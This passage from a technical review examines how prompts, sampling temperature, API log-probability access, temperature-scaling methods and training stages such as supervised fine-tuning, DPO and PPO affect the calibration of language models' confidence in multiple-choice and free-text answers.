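Accuracy also varied across the four prompts without step-by-step reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 4.8 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 37.0 points for Gemma-3-4B. Model size didn't predict this gap on any of the five datasets. If confidence stays the same when accuracy falls, overconfidence rises by the same number of points.

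Some of these gaps probably reflect scoring errors. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek had a gap of 91.6 points on film reviews, so its accuracy was at most 8.4% under one prompt. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, which suggests that the scorer missed many of the model's answers.

### Choosing a prompt by label mass

Müller and colleagues selected whichever of their four prompts had the highest label mass. An advantage of this rule is that it doesn't use the correct answers, so it can't directly favor a prompt with a low ECE. In the main text they describe choosing a prompt for each model, but in the appendix they report choosing one prompt for all models.

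That prompt, which ended in "Correct Answer:", had an average label mass of 0.64 when base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models were weighted equally. The runner-up, which ended in "The label of the correct answer choice is", had 0.61. The choice between them depends on the weights, because the runner-up would win by 0.56 to 0.54 if base models counted for half of the average and the two tuned groups for a quarter each.

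For base models alone, the plain prompt without instructions worked best, giving more than twice the label mass of the selected prompt. Two of the three groups in the average are tuned, so the selection rule tends to favor prompts that suit tuned models. The base models then have to answer in a format they would seldom continue with a letter, which may worsen their calibration and make the effect of tuning look smaller.

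Choosing the best prompt for each model wouldn't fully solve this, because base and tuned models would then differ in their prompts as well as their training. High label mass also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Wiegreffe and colleagues showed. Measuring label-normalized ECE for every model under all four prompts would be more informative. Müller and colleagues published plots for all four prompts but ran structured decoding only with the selected prompt.

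### Reporting the spread

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reporting the spread of accuracy over a fixed set of prompts. The same practice would make ECE much easier to interpret, particularly in comparisons of base and tuned models. In this invented example, tuning raises ECE under every prompt:

| Prompt | Base model | Tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
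| Instruction first | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Worked examples | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

A study that tested the base model with the plain question and the tuned model with worked examples would report a rise of 0.12. A study that used worked examples for the base model and put the instruction first for the tuned model would report a fall of 0.04. With matching prompts, the rise is between 0.03 and 0.07.

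An evaluator should therefore fix the prompts in advance, run both models on the same questions with each prompt, and publish the lowest and highest ECE along with the difference between the models for every prompt. Some of the spread will be sampling noise. One way to check is the paired bootstrap in *Mind the Gap*, which repeatedly resamples the questions and recomputes the difference in ECE between two methods. It would work equally well for two prompts. The evaluator also has to publish the number of prompts, because adding prompts can widen the gap between the lowest and highest ECE but cannot narrow it.

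## Temperature in sampling and in rescaling

Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature changes every confidence score without changing any answers, even when the prompt and answer tokens are fixed. Temperature has two uses. Sampling temperature controls how a model draws its tokens, and it can accidentally affect confidence scores through a software setting. In temperature scaling, the evaluator deliberately corrects the scores by choosing the temperature that makes confidence match accuracy.

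### The softmax with a temperature

With temperature T, the softmax becomes

p_T(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An evaluator who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total. For the label-normalized probabilities in the nitrogen example, this gives:

| Option | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B nitrogen | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
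| A oxygen | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| D carbon dioxide | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| C argon | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The answer is nitrogen in every column. As *SupportCal* (2026) explains, dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the prediction can't change. As T approaches zero, confidence in nitrogen approaches 1, and as T grows, it approaches 0.25.

The evaluator can normalize over the letters before or after applying the temperature, because the ratio between two letters depends only on their own logits. Raw confidence also depends on every other token. Suppose that, of the probability outside the four letters, 0.01 is spread evenly over 100,000 unlikely tokens. At T = 2.5, those tokens gain so much combined weight that raw confidence in nitrogen falls from 0.42 to about 0.004, while label-normalized confidence is still 0.44. A temperature well above 1 is therefore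 useful only for confidence restricted to the answer options.

### What software and interfaces return

Text-generation programs often apply a temperature and then discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. A program may report log-probabilities from before or after these steps.

vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, reports them from before by default. Its user guide, in the part headed *Differences from V0*, lists four modes: raw or processed log-probabilities, and raw or processed logits. The raw values come straight from the model, and the processed ones include temperature, top-k and top-p. An answer on vLLM's forum, in the thread *How to get probs directly*, also places the default calculation before temperature and truncation. vLLM's developers changed the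 processed modes to return the final values because some reinforcement learning software needs them.

The wrong mode can make a calibrated model look overconfident. If a model always gives its top letter a probability of 0.70, as in the nitrogen example, and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero. With processed log-probabilities and a sampling temperature of 0.5, the evaluator would record a confidence of 0.91 and an ECE of 0.21. With top-k set to 1, every answer would have a recorded confidence of 1.

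An evaluator can test whether an undocumented interface reports log-probabilities from before or after temperature scaling by sending the same prompt at two temperatures. In the example, the log-probabilities of "B" and "A" differ by 1.25 at a temperature of 1. If the difference is still 1.25 at a temperature of 0.5, the interface reports values from before scaling. If it doubles to 2.5, the interface reports values from after scaling, and the evaluator can undo the temperature but can't recover tokens that truncation removed.

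Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, and OpenAI's interface gave them probabilities but no logits. Some other proprietary models don't return log-probabilities. Microsoft's Azure documentation lists both temperature and log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user writes that OpenAI has offered no log-probabilities for its reasoning models since o1-preview, and none for gpt-5-chat.

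Some later OpenAI models return log-probabilities when the user turns reasoning off, but support is uneven. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from both models, except when requesting structured output, which produced an empty list. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another user reports that a request for the top 20 tokens worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini. These are individual reports, and OpenAI may have changed the behavior since. When the request works, the resulting confidence describes the model without its reasoning.

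Access to log-probabilities for Google's models depends on the interface. A reply in the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* states that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface does not yet support them for Gemini. The question was about Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* obtained option probabilities for the newer Gemini 3 Flash, so there was at least one way to get them.

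### Confidence from repeated samples

Without log-probabilities, an evaluator can ask the same question n times and use the share of replies that agree. If the model gives an answer with probability p, and k of n independent draws produce it, then

confidence = k/n

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.70, the standard error is 0.145 with ten draws, 0.065 with 50 and 0.046 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

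Ten draws also allow only eleven possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This is a particular problem near 1, where tuned models put many of their answers. When all ten draws agree, the evaluator records a confidence of 1, which happens 74% of the time if the true probability is 0.97 and 35% of the time even if it is 0.90.

Sampling noise alone can produce miscalibration. Take a model that gives its top letter 0.70 on every question and is right 70% of the time. Confidence estimates from ten draws scatter around 0.70, but accuracy is 0.70 whatever the estimate. If each possible estimate has its own bin, ECE is about 0.11 with ten draws and 0.08 with 20, instead of zero. The upward bias from choosing the most common answer is also larger with fewer draws. When two answers are equally likely, the more common one averages 62% of ten draws, compared with 56% of 50.

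More draws do not remove the effect of temperature, because the share converges to the probability at the sampling temperature. For the nitrogen question, with replies restricted to the four letters, that probability is 0.91 at T = 0.5 and 0.44 at T = 2.5. Truncation has a similar effect. With top-p at 0.7, any one-token answer with a probability of 0.70 or more is the only token left, so every draw returns it and confidence is 1.

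### The sampled baseline in *Just Ask for Calibration*

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models on factual questions and found that confidence stated in words or numbers was typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with half the ECE. The caption of the opening chart labels this baseline "log probabilities", but the researchers estimated it from ten samples per question because many proprietary models offered no token probabilities at the time. Another language model judged which answers were equivalent, and the confidence was the share of samples giving the most common answer.

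The comparison is therefore between stated confidence and agreement among ten replies. Agreement is in one respect the better measure for free-text answers, because it counts different wordings of the same answer together. But unlike exact token probabilities, it has the coarse steps and sampling noise described above. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples with GPT-3.5 Turbo and found no meaningful improvement, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

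Tian and colleagues used temperature 1 and no truncation for Llama-2-70B-Chat, but used each provider's default sampling settings for the proprietary models. The default top-p was 1.0 for OpenAI's models and 0.7 for Anthropic's Claude models. The Claude baseline may be overconfident partly because truncation removed the less likely answers before the researchers counted them.

They also applied temperature scaling to both kinds of confidence. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the ECEs were:

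| Model | Ten samples | Ten samples, scaled | Stated | Stated, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.084 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.084 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.149 | 0.265 | 0.103 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.176 | 0.204 | 0.054 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.196 | 0.053 |

The "stated" columns are for the simplest prompt, which asks for one guess and its probability. Before scaling, stated confidence and the sampled baseline perform fairly similarly, and the baseline is better for both Claude models. Scaling improves stated confidence much more than it improves the baseline.

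The coarse steps may explain part of this. When all ten replies agree, the estimated probabilities are 1 for that answer and 0 for every other, and raising these to any positive power leaves them unchanged. Scaling therefore can't lower a sampled share of 1 unless the evaluator first moves it slightly below 1, though it can lower a token probability of 0.97. The paper does not mention such a step. Its results are good evidence for asking a model to state its confidence when log-probabilities are unavailable, but they do not show that scaled token probabilities would be worse.

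The paper's description of ECE is also ambiguous because it mentions squared errors. The reported ECEs are probably averages of absolute gaps, as in the usual definition. An average of squared gaps can't exceed the Brier score for the same predictions, but for one method with Claude 1 on TruthfulQA, the scaled ECE (0.358) is higher than the scaled Brier score (0.340).

### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling normally uses questions with known answers. The evaluator chooses the T that gives those correct answers the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest average log loss:

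T* = argmin_T −Σₙ log p_T(correct answer to question n)

The evaluator then applies T* to new questions. Suppose a test has two options per question, and a model always gives its top answer 0.90 but is right only 75% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1. Setting T = 2 takes their square root, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. ECE falls from 0.15 to zero.

A single T can be wrong for every part of the test. Suppose half the questions are about history, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are about law, where it is right 60% of the time. Accuracy is still 75% overall. At T = 2, the model is underconfident by 0.15 on history and overconfident by 0.15 on law. These errors cancel in the combined ECE, so it doesn't show that T = 2 worsened calibration on history, where the original confidence was perfectly calibrated.

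### A fixed temperature of 2.5

Kadavath and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that a single temperature can correct a tuned model's calibration. The model, which Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, appeared badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Using the same temperature for all three makes the result more convincing, because fitting one to each evaluation would have made success easier.

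They expected some miscalibration because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behavior that earns the most reward. They also cite earlier tests for gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. Both results are consistent with tuning multiplying the logits by some factor. With a factor of 2.5, a base model's confidence of 0.44 in nitrogen would rise to 0.70.

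This was a quick experiment in a paper mainly about base models. Kadavath and colleagues use calibration charts to show the improvement, but they don't explain how they chose the temperature of 2.5. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning could distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

### Fitting to the base model

He and colleagues tested whether one temperature suits every task. They fitted a separate T for each of seven tasks, using Llama-2-Chat 70B and only five example questions per task. Five answers are too few to estimate accuracy well, so they matched the tuned model's probabilities to those of its base model:

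T* = argmin_T Σₙ KL(p_base,n ‖ p_tuned,n,T)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. He and colleagues put the five questions in all 120 possible orders. For each order, they used the first four questions as worked examples and compared the two models' probabilities for the last one.

| Task | Fitted T |
|---|---|
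| OpenBookQA | 1.25 |
| HellaSwag | 1.29 |
| IMDB | 1.33 |
| MMLU | 2.27 |
| LogiQA | 2.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.05 |
| CivilComments | 3.62 |

For the nitrogen question, the lowest of these temperatures would reduce 0.70 to 0.62, and the highest would reduce it to 0.38. Tuning therefore did not multiply this model's logits by the same factor on every task.

He and colleagues also report ECE for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Averaging their results with equal weight for every subject gives:

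| Method | Average ECE | Subjects where ECE rose |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.174 | not applicable |
| T fitted to five correct answers | 0.150 | 23 |
| T = 2.5 | 0.112 | 15 |
| T fitted to the base model | 0.096 | 8 |

On a different company's model, the fixed temperature of 2.5 works fairly well on average, but it worsens calibration where the model was already close to calibrated. It lowered ECE from 0.313 to 0.077 on professional law but raised it from 0.072 to 0.235 on jurisprudence. Some of the remaining error is noise, because the subjects average only about 250 questions.

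Fitting to the base model goes wrong when the two models choose different answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, point out that the base model's confidence then reflects the accuracy of its own answer, not the tuned model's. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of the questions, and on those the base model is right 30% of the time and the tuned model 50%. Copying the confidence of a perfectly calibrated base model would leave the tuned model underconfident by 0.20 on those questions, adding 0.04 to its ECE.

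Disagreements can also inflate the temperature. Suppose there are two options, and the tuned model gives nitrogen 0.90 while the base model gives it 0.40. No temperature can bring the tuned model's confidence in its own answer below 0.50, so the best match is an infinite T. Luo and colleagues state that this happens with any number of options, K, whenever the base model gives the tuned model's answer less than 1/K, but that is not always true with four options. If the tuned model's probabilities are those in the nitrogen example, and the base model gives oxygen 0.76, nitrogen 0.20 and the other gases 0.02 each, the best T is about 2.2. Disagreements of this kind still tend to push T up.

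Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) fits T only on questions where the chat model and the reference model choose the same answer, and it doesn't require the correct answers. With a separate temperature for each MMLU subject, it reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086, while ordinary temperature scaling, which uses the correct answers, reached 0.098. The reference can also come from a different model family. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B as reference, GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

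### Using the base model's probabilities directly

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to free-text answers. In its simplest method, the tuned model writes the answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives the answer's tokens. Another version avoids running the base model for each new answer by training a small linear layer to convert the tuned model's internal states into those of the base model.

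The table gives ECE for the simpler method and three alternatives. TriviaQA has no DACA column because that method is for multiple-choice questions.

| Tuned model | MMLU: unscaled | T from answers | DACA | Base scoring | TriviaQA: unscaled | T from answers | Base scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.257 | 0.226 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.341 | 0.090 | 0.112 |
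| Olmo2-7B | 0.247 | 0.171 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.212 | 0.029 | 0.027 |

The MMLU results for Qwen and Olmo2 look odd because DACA, which also fits temperatures, did far better without using the correct answers than temperature scaling did with them. Either the fit to correct answers missed a much better temperature, or DACA benefited from fitting several. In both cases, temperature scaling can reduce ECE below the high level left by the fit to correct answers.

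The base model was a less reliable reference on harder free-text tests. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the three models had an ECE of 0.21 to 0.32 with base scoring, but below 0.10 with a temperature fitted to correct answers. Tan and colleagues' scoring rule may also contribute to these errors. It averages the token probabilities, so "Carbon dioxide" in the earlier length example would get (0.05 + 0.98)/2 = 0.52, more than ten times the probability of the whole phrase.

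### A temperature for each token

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single temperature with a small add-on network that predicts one for each token from the model's internal state. The method divides all the logits at a position by the same temperature, so the most probable token doesn't change.

They train the network on general instructions and responses that have nothing to do with the test questions. When the model's top token matches the training text, the loss rewards a higher probability for it. When it doesn't match, the loss pulls the distribution towards giving every token the same probability. A weight α sets the balance between the two. If the network could choose the whole distribution freely, and the top token were right with probability a, the lowest loss would come from giving that token a probability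 of about

(1 − α)a / [(1 − α)a + α(1 − a)]

This equals a, the calibrated answer, when α = 0.5, the value used in their main experiments. With α = 0.6 and a = 0.70, it would be 0.61, so a larger α causes underconfidence.

| Model | Test | Unscaled ECE | One temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
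| Llama-2-13B-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |

The small gains from a single temperature don't contradict Kadavath and colleagues' findings. Xie and colleagues fitted that temperature to ordinary response text, where only a small share of the tokens state a fact or an answer. A temperature that suits words like "the" may be far too low for an answer letter. The adaptive method can give the letter a different temperature, which is probably why it does so much better on MMLU.

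### Scale and ranking

If a single temperature makes a model well calibrated, its miscalibration was mainly a problem of scale. Its confidence was too high, but it still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For many uses, that tendency matters more than calibration, and temperature scaling can't create it.

Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. They had each model write a short reply, then took the probability and the logit of the answer letter in it. Nearly all the models were overconfident. The table gives the AUC for some of them.

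| Model | Accuracy | AUC, probability | AUC, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 0.633 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | not available |

Probabilities ranked answers better than logits in 10 of the 12 models with both scores. Logits are at a disadvantage because only the differences between them determine the probabilities, so a high logit on one question and a low one on another can correspond to the same probability.

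More accurate models had higher AUCs, with a correlation of 0.83 for probabilities, but accuracy did not correlate significantly with calibration error (−0.21). Plaut and colleagues conclude that tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it. This is well supported for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B but less convincing for SOLAR and Mixtral, whose scores were only slightly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. The study did not test any base models, so it can't show how much of the ranking the models lost in tuning.

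Confidence that ranks right answers above wrong ones is useful even when it isn't calibrated. Plaut and colleagues let models decline to answer and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −2 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p), so a calibrated model should answer whenever its confidence is above 2/3. For the miscalibrated models, they instead chose a threshold using 20 questions with known answers. Per 100 questions, Llama 3 8B's score rose from −24.3 to 10.3, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2.

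With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence, although it never changes the ranking of options within a question. Suppose the top answer on one question has probability 0.70 and three other options have 0.10 each, while the top answer on another question has 0.68 and the only other option has 0.32. At T = 2.5, the first confidence falls to 0.42 and the second only to 0.57. An evaluator who reports AUC should therefore recompute it after scaling.

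### What a successful repair leaves open

A good fit does not show that the original confidence was calibrated. If a model assigns its answers a probability of 0.99 and gets 70% of them right, its original probabilities are overconfident, even if a suitable T would lower them to 0.70. When an overconfident model's accuracy is above chance, some temperature can always match its average confidence to its accuracy, because raising T gradually lowers confidence towards 1/K. The stronger test is whether a temperature fitted on one task also works on others. Kadavath and colleagues' model passed this test on three evaluations, but the results for Llama-2-Chat 70B were mixed.

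An evaluator also can't tell from the fitted temperature alone what caused the overconfidence. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, but the evaluator samples at T = 0.5 and records processed log-probabilities. The best correction is T = 2, which exactly reverses the software setting. An evaluator who didn't know about the setting could easily attribute the factor of 2 to tuning.

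## Base and tuned models compared with extraction held fixed

When a study reports a higher ECE for a tuned model than for its base model, the evaluator has often prompted the two models differently. The base model typically gets a plain document with worked examples, while the tuned model gets a single question in a chat template. The gap in ECE then combines the effects of the tuning, the examples and the template. The rise in ECE that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 after tuning may come from a comparison like this.

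Testing the tuned model both in plain text and with its chat template separates the effect of tuning from that of the prompt. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this on MMLU, the template accounted for an average of 17% of the combined rise from tuning and the template.

A fair comparison of base and tuned models uses the same questions, wording, option order and worked examples for both, with a chat template for both or for neither. The evaluator also has to read the same token, apply the same temperature and bin the same set of predictions. If the evaluator uses raw confidence, even an identical prompt is not enough, because the two models can assign very different total probability to the answer labels.

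### Free-text answers with and without the template

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested tuned models both in their chat templates and on the plain prompt used for the base models. They used 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table counts high-confidence errors, which are wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last column, calculated from these counts, is the share of the total increase that was already present on the plain prompt.

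| Model | Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template | Share present on the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the increase in high-confidence errors. The counts support this narrowly for Mistral but not for Qwen or Llama. The ratios support it better. Tuning multiplied Mistral's high-confidence errors by 13.7, and the change of prompt multiplied them by another 1.9. The corresponding factors were 4.1 and 2.4 for Qwen and 6.0 and 5.9 for Llama. With the base models' prompt, tuning increased high-confidence errors in all three models.

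The geometric mean may exaggerate the template's effect if the template makes a model answer in full sentences, because highly predictable words raise this score without making the answer more likely to be right.

Another experiment compared five pairs of base and tuned models, with the tuned models in their chat templates. The base models had ECEs of 0.017 to 0.097, and the tuned models 0.262 to 0.400. But the tuned model in every pair was also less accurate, by 8 to 11 percentage points, which could account for roughly a fifth to two fifths of the rise in ECE if confidence stayed the same. Tuned Qwen3-8B made 1,768 high-confidence errors in this experiment and 924 in the comparison of prompts, although both used the same number of questions.

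Another result may depend on the sampling settings. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new replies to each question that a tuned model had got wrong with high confidence, the model repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases. They describe these errors as stable features of the model. But they used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, which leaves no alternative to any token with a probability above 0.90. An answer whose geometric mean token probability is at least 0.95 usually consists mostly of such tokens, so these settings would produce much of the repetition by themselves.

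### Public checkpoints at each stage of training

Some developers publish a model after each stage of training, so an evaluator can keep the prompt fixed and see which stage changes the confidence. He et al. did this for two series of 7-billion-parameter models, using plain-text MMLU questions with bracketed letters and no worked examples.

The AlpacaFarm series starts with Llama. Its developers fine-tuned the model on instructions and responses, then applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. Confidence rose at both stages. The Zephyr series starts with Mistral 7B. Its developers applied supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of conversations, and then DPO. Supervised fine-tuning left confidence unchanged, and DPO raised it sharply. The supervised version of Mistral was the only tuned model in the study that kept its base model's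 calibration.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for DPO with label-normalized confidence. The experiments again started from Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, and every model was prompted to begin its reply with the answer letter. DPO clearly worsened both ECE and the Brier score on MMLU and TruthfulQA. Because the confidences were normalized, a change in label mass can't explain the worse scores.

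An older study found more harm in the supervised stage. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B separately on two instruction datasets, which they cut to the same size. One was Alpaca, which OpenAI's models generated from 175 human-written tasks, and the other was OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They tested the models on MMLU with five worked examples, on predicting the next token of ordinary text, and on predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia.

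Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration, more so with the Alpaca dataset than with OpenAssistant. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was at first better calibrated than the original Llama, but its ECE rose quickly with further passes through the data. The researchers attribute Alpaca's larger effect to its less varied responses. That is plausible, but they compared only two datasets, which also differ in other ways.

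They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, ECE often changed by only about 0.001 as training continued. Their best-known finding is that preference training did no significant further harm to calibration, but they also used LoRA there, when they applied PPO to the model already tuned on Alpaca. The small effect could therefore come from PPO itself or from LoRA's limits on how far the model could change. In the AlpacaFarm series, where He and colleagues tested released checkpoints, confidence continued to rise during PPO.

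In a newer series, both stages appeared to raise the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answers are correct. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the model's uncertainty about its first token, and preference training then widened the logit gaps between the chosen tokens and the alternatives. Across all these checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning can leave calibration intact but often doesn't. The comparisons can't show why, because each developer changed the data, the algorithm and the length of training at the same time.

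### Training only the format or only the choice

He et al. also trained their own models, which gives more direct evidence about causes. They used Llama 7B and a toy task of picking the option that contained a particular English word. The base model got 70.3% of these questions right. They then trained six versions with LoRA for 500 steps, changing which part of the answer the training rewarded, and tested each version on MMLU, which was not in the training data.

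In the supervised versions, the loss covered the opening bracket, the letter or both. In the DPO versions, the preferred and rejected replies differed in format ("(A)" preferred over "It's (A)"), in the letter or in both.

| Training | What it targeted | Accuracy on the toy task | Calibration on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Format | 63.5% | Close to the base model with worked examples |
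| Supervised | Choice | 100% | Overconfident |
| Supervised | Both | 100% | Overconfident |
| DPO | Format | 95.8% | Close to the base model with worked examples |
| DPO | Choice | 100% | Most overconfident |
| DPO | Both | 99.95% | Overconfident |

Training on the format made the models more likely to open with a bracket but barely changed their MMLU confidence, accuracy or ECE relative to the base model with worked examples. Training on the choice made models overconfident on questions unrelated to the toy task. The base model and test were the same throughout, so the training must have caused the difference.

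The toy task suggests how this could happen. Once a model answers every training question correctly, it can always lower its loss by giving the correct letter more probability. It can do this easily by widening the logit gaps between letters on all questions, which has the same effect on confidence as a temperature below 1. On MMLU, where the model makes many more mistakes, the wider gaps make it overconfident.

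The DPO version that targeted format complicates the explanation, because its accuracy on the toy task rose from 70.3% to 95.8%. DPO compares the probabilities of complete replies, and

P("(A") = P("(") · P("A" after "(")

Training the model to prefer "(A)" therefore also rewards a higher probability for the letter after the bracket. This version must have learned something about the choice, yet its calibration on MMLU stayed close to the base model's, possibly because it could satisfy most preferences by changing its opening token and had little incentive to change the letter's probability. If so, training the choice does not always cause overconfidence, and the strength of that training also matters.

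The evidence comes from one early Llama model, trained with LoRA on an artificial task in which every question has an obvious answer. It shows that training on choices can damage calibration elsewhere, but not that this is how commercial chat models became overconfident. Developers train those models mainly on open-ended conversations, where format and content are hard to separate. For this reason, He and colleagues call the schemes a proof of concept.

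### Why DPO can sharpen probabilities

The DPO objective itself favors large differences in probability. Let π₀ be the model before DPO, π the model during training, w the preferred reply and l the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]

Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and β is a number that the developer sets. If raters prefer w with probability q, the average loss is lowest when σ(m) = q. Solving for the new odds gives

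π(w)/π(l) = [π₀(w)/π₀(l)] · (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

Suppose a model starts with even odds between two answers, and 60% of raters prefer "nitrogen". With β = 0.05, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of "nitrogen" are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9997. If raters always prefer the same answer, raising its odds always lowers the loss further. Supervised fine-tuning on data in which 60% of the responses were "nitrogen" would reach its lowest loss at a probability of 0.60. Developers usually stop training well before DPO reaches its lowest loss, so the formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

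*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data: supervised fine-tuning, DPO at β = 0.05, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several replies to the same prompt against one another. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and GRPO made calibration worse.

For classification tasks, the rejected reply in each DPO pair was a randomly chosen wrong label, so DPO directly trained the model's choice of label, much as in He and colleagues' most overconfident version. But the starting model was already an instruction-tuned chat model, and the supervised fine-tuning used labeled answers to specific tasks, so the good result for supervised fine-tuning doesn't show that general instruction tuning preserves a base model's calibration.

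*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* also suggests that whether preference training worsens calibration depends on the objective. Its method adds a setting called global temperature, and a value of 1 gives ordinary DPO. Raising it during training quickly made calibration better than it was before preference training, while accuracy on the multiple-choice tests held up.

Confidence that models state in words also rises after preference training, but the explanation may be different. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompt to public checkpoints from before and after PPO or DPO and asked for a confidence from 0 to 10. The later checkpoints gave high numbers more often. The researchers also tested a reward model, which scores replies during PPO, on pairs of identical replies with different confidence statements. Among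 replies that people had preferred, it scored the more confident version higher 2,884 times and the less confident version higher 89 times. Among replies that people had rejected, the counts were 2,598 and 374. A reward model scores only the text of a reply, so this bias acts on stated confidence and can't directly explain high letter probabilities.

### One letter prompt for models from five providers

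Müller and colleagues extended OpenAI's GPT-4 experiment to open models. They tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen and Google, including versions that DeepSeek had trained further. The questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GPQA and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. They gave every model the same prompt with three worked examples and read label-normalized probabilities at temperature 1.

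Instruction tuning raised ECE in most model families. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct. The researchers held the prompt fixed and normalized the probabilities, so neither the template nor format uncertainty explains this pattern. Oh and Hwang, who had earlier used one method to compare both versions of each model, also found that letter choices were less well calibrated after tuning.

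The study directly compares only five pairs of base and tuned models, from three of its providers: two from Mistral, two from Meta and one from Qwen. OpenAI's open models have no base versions in the study, and the researchers excluded the base version of Gemma because it put too little probability on the letters. Some pairs also combine different releases, such as the base Llama 3.1 70B with the tuned Llama 3.3 70B.

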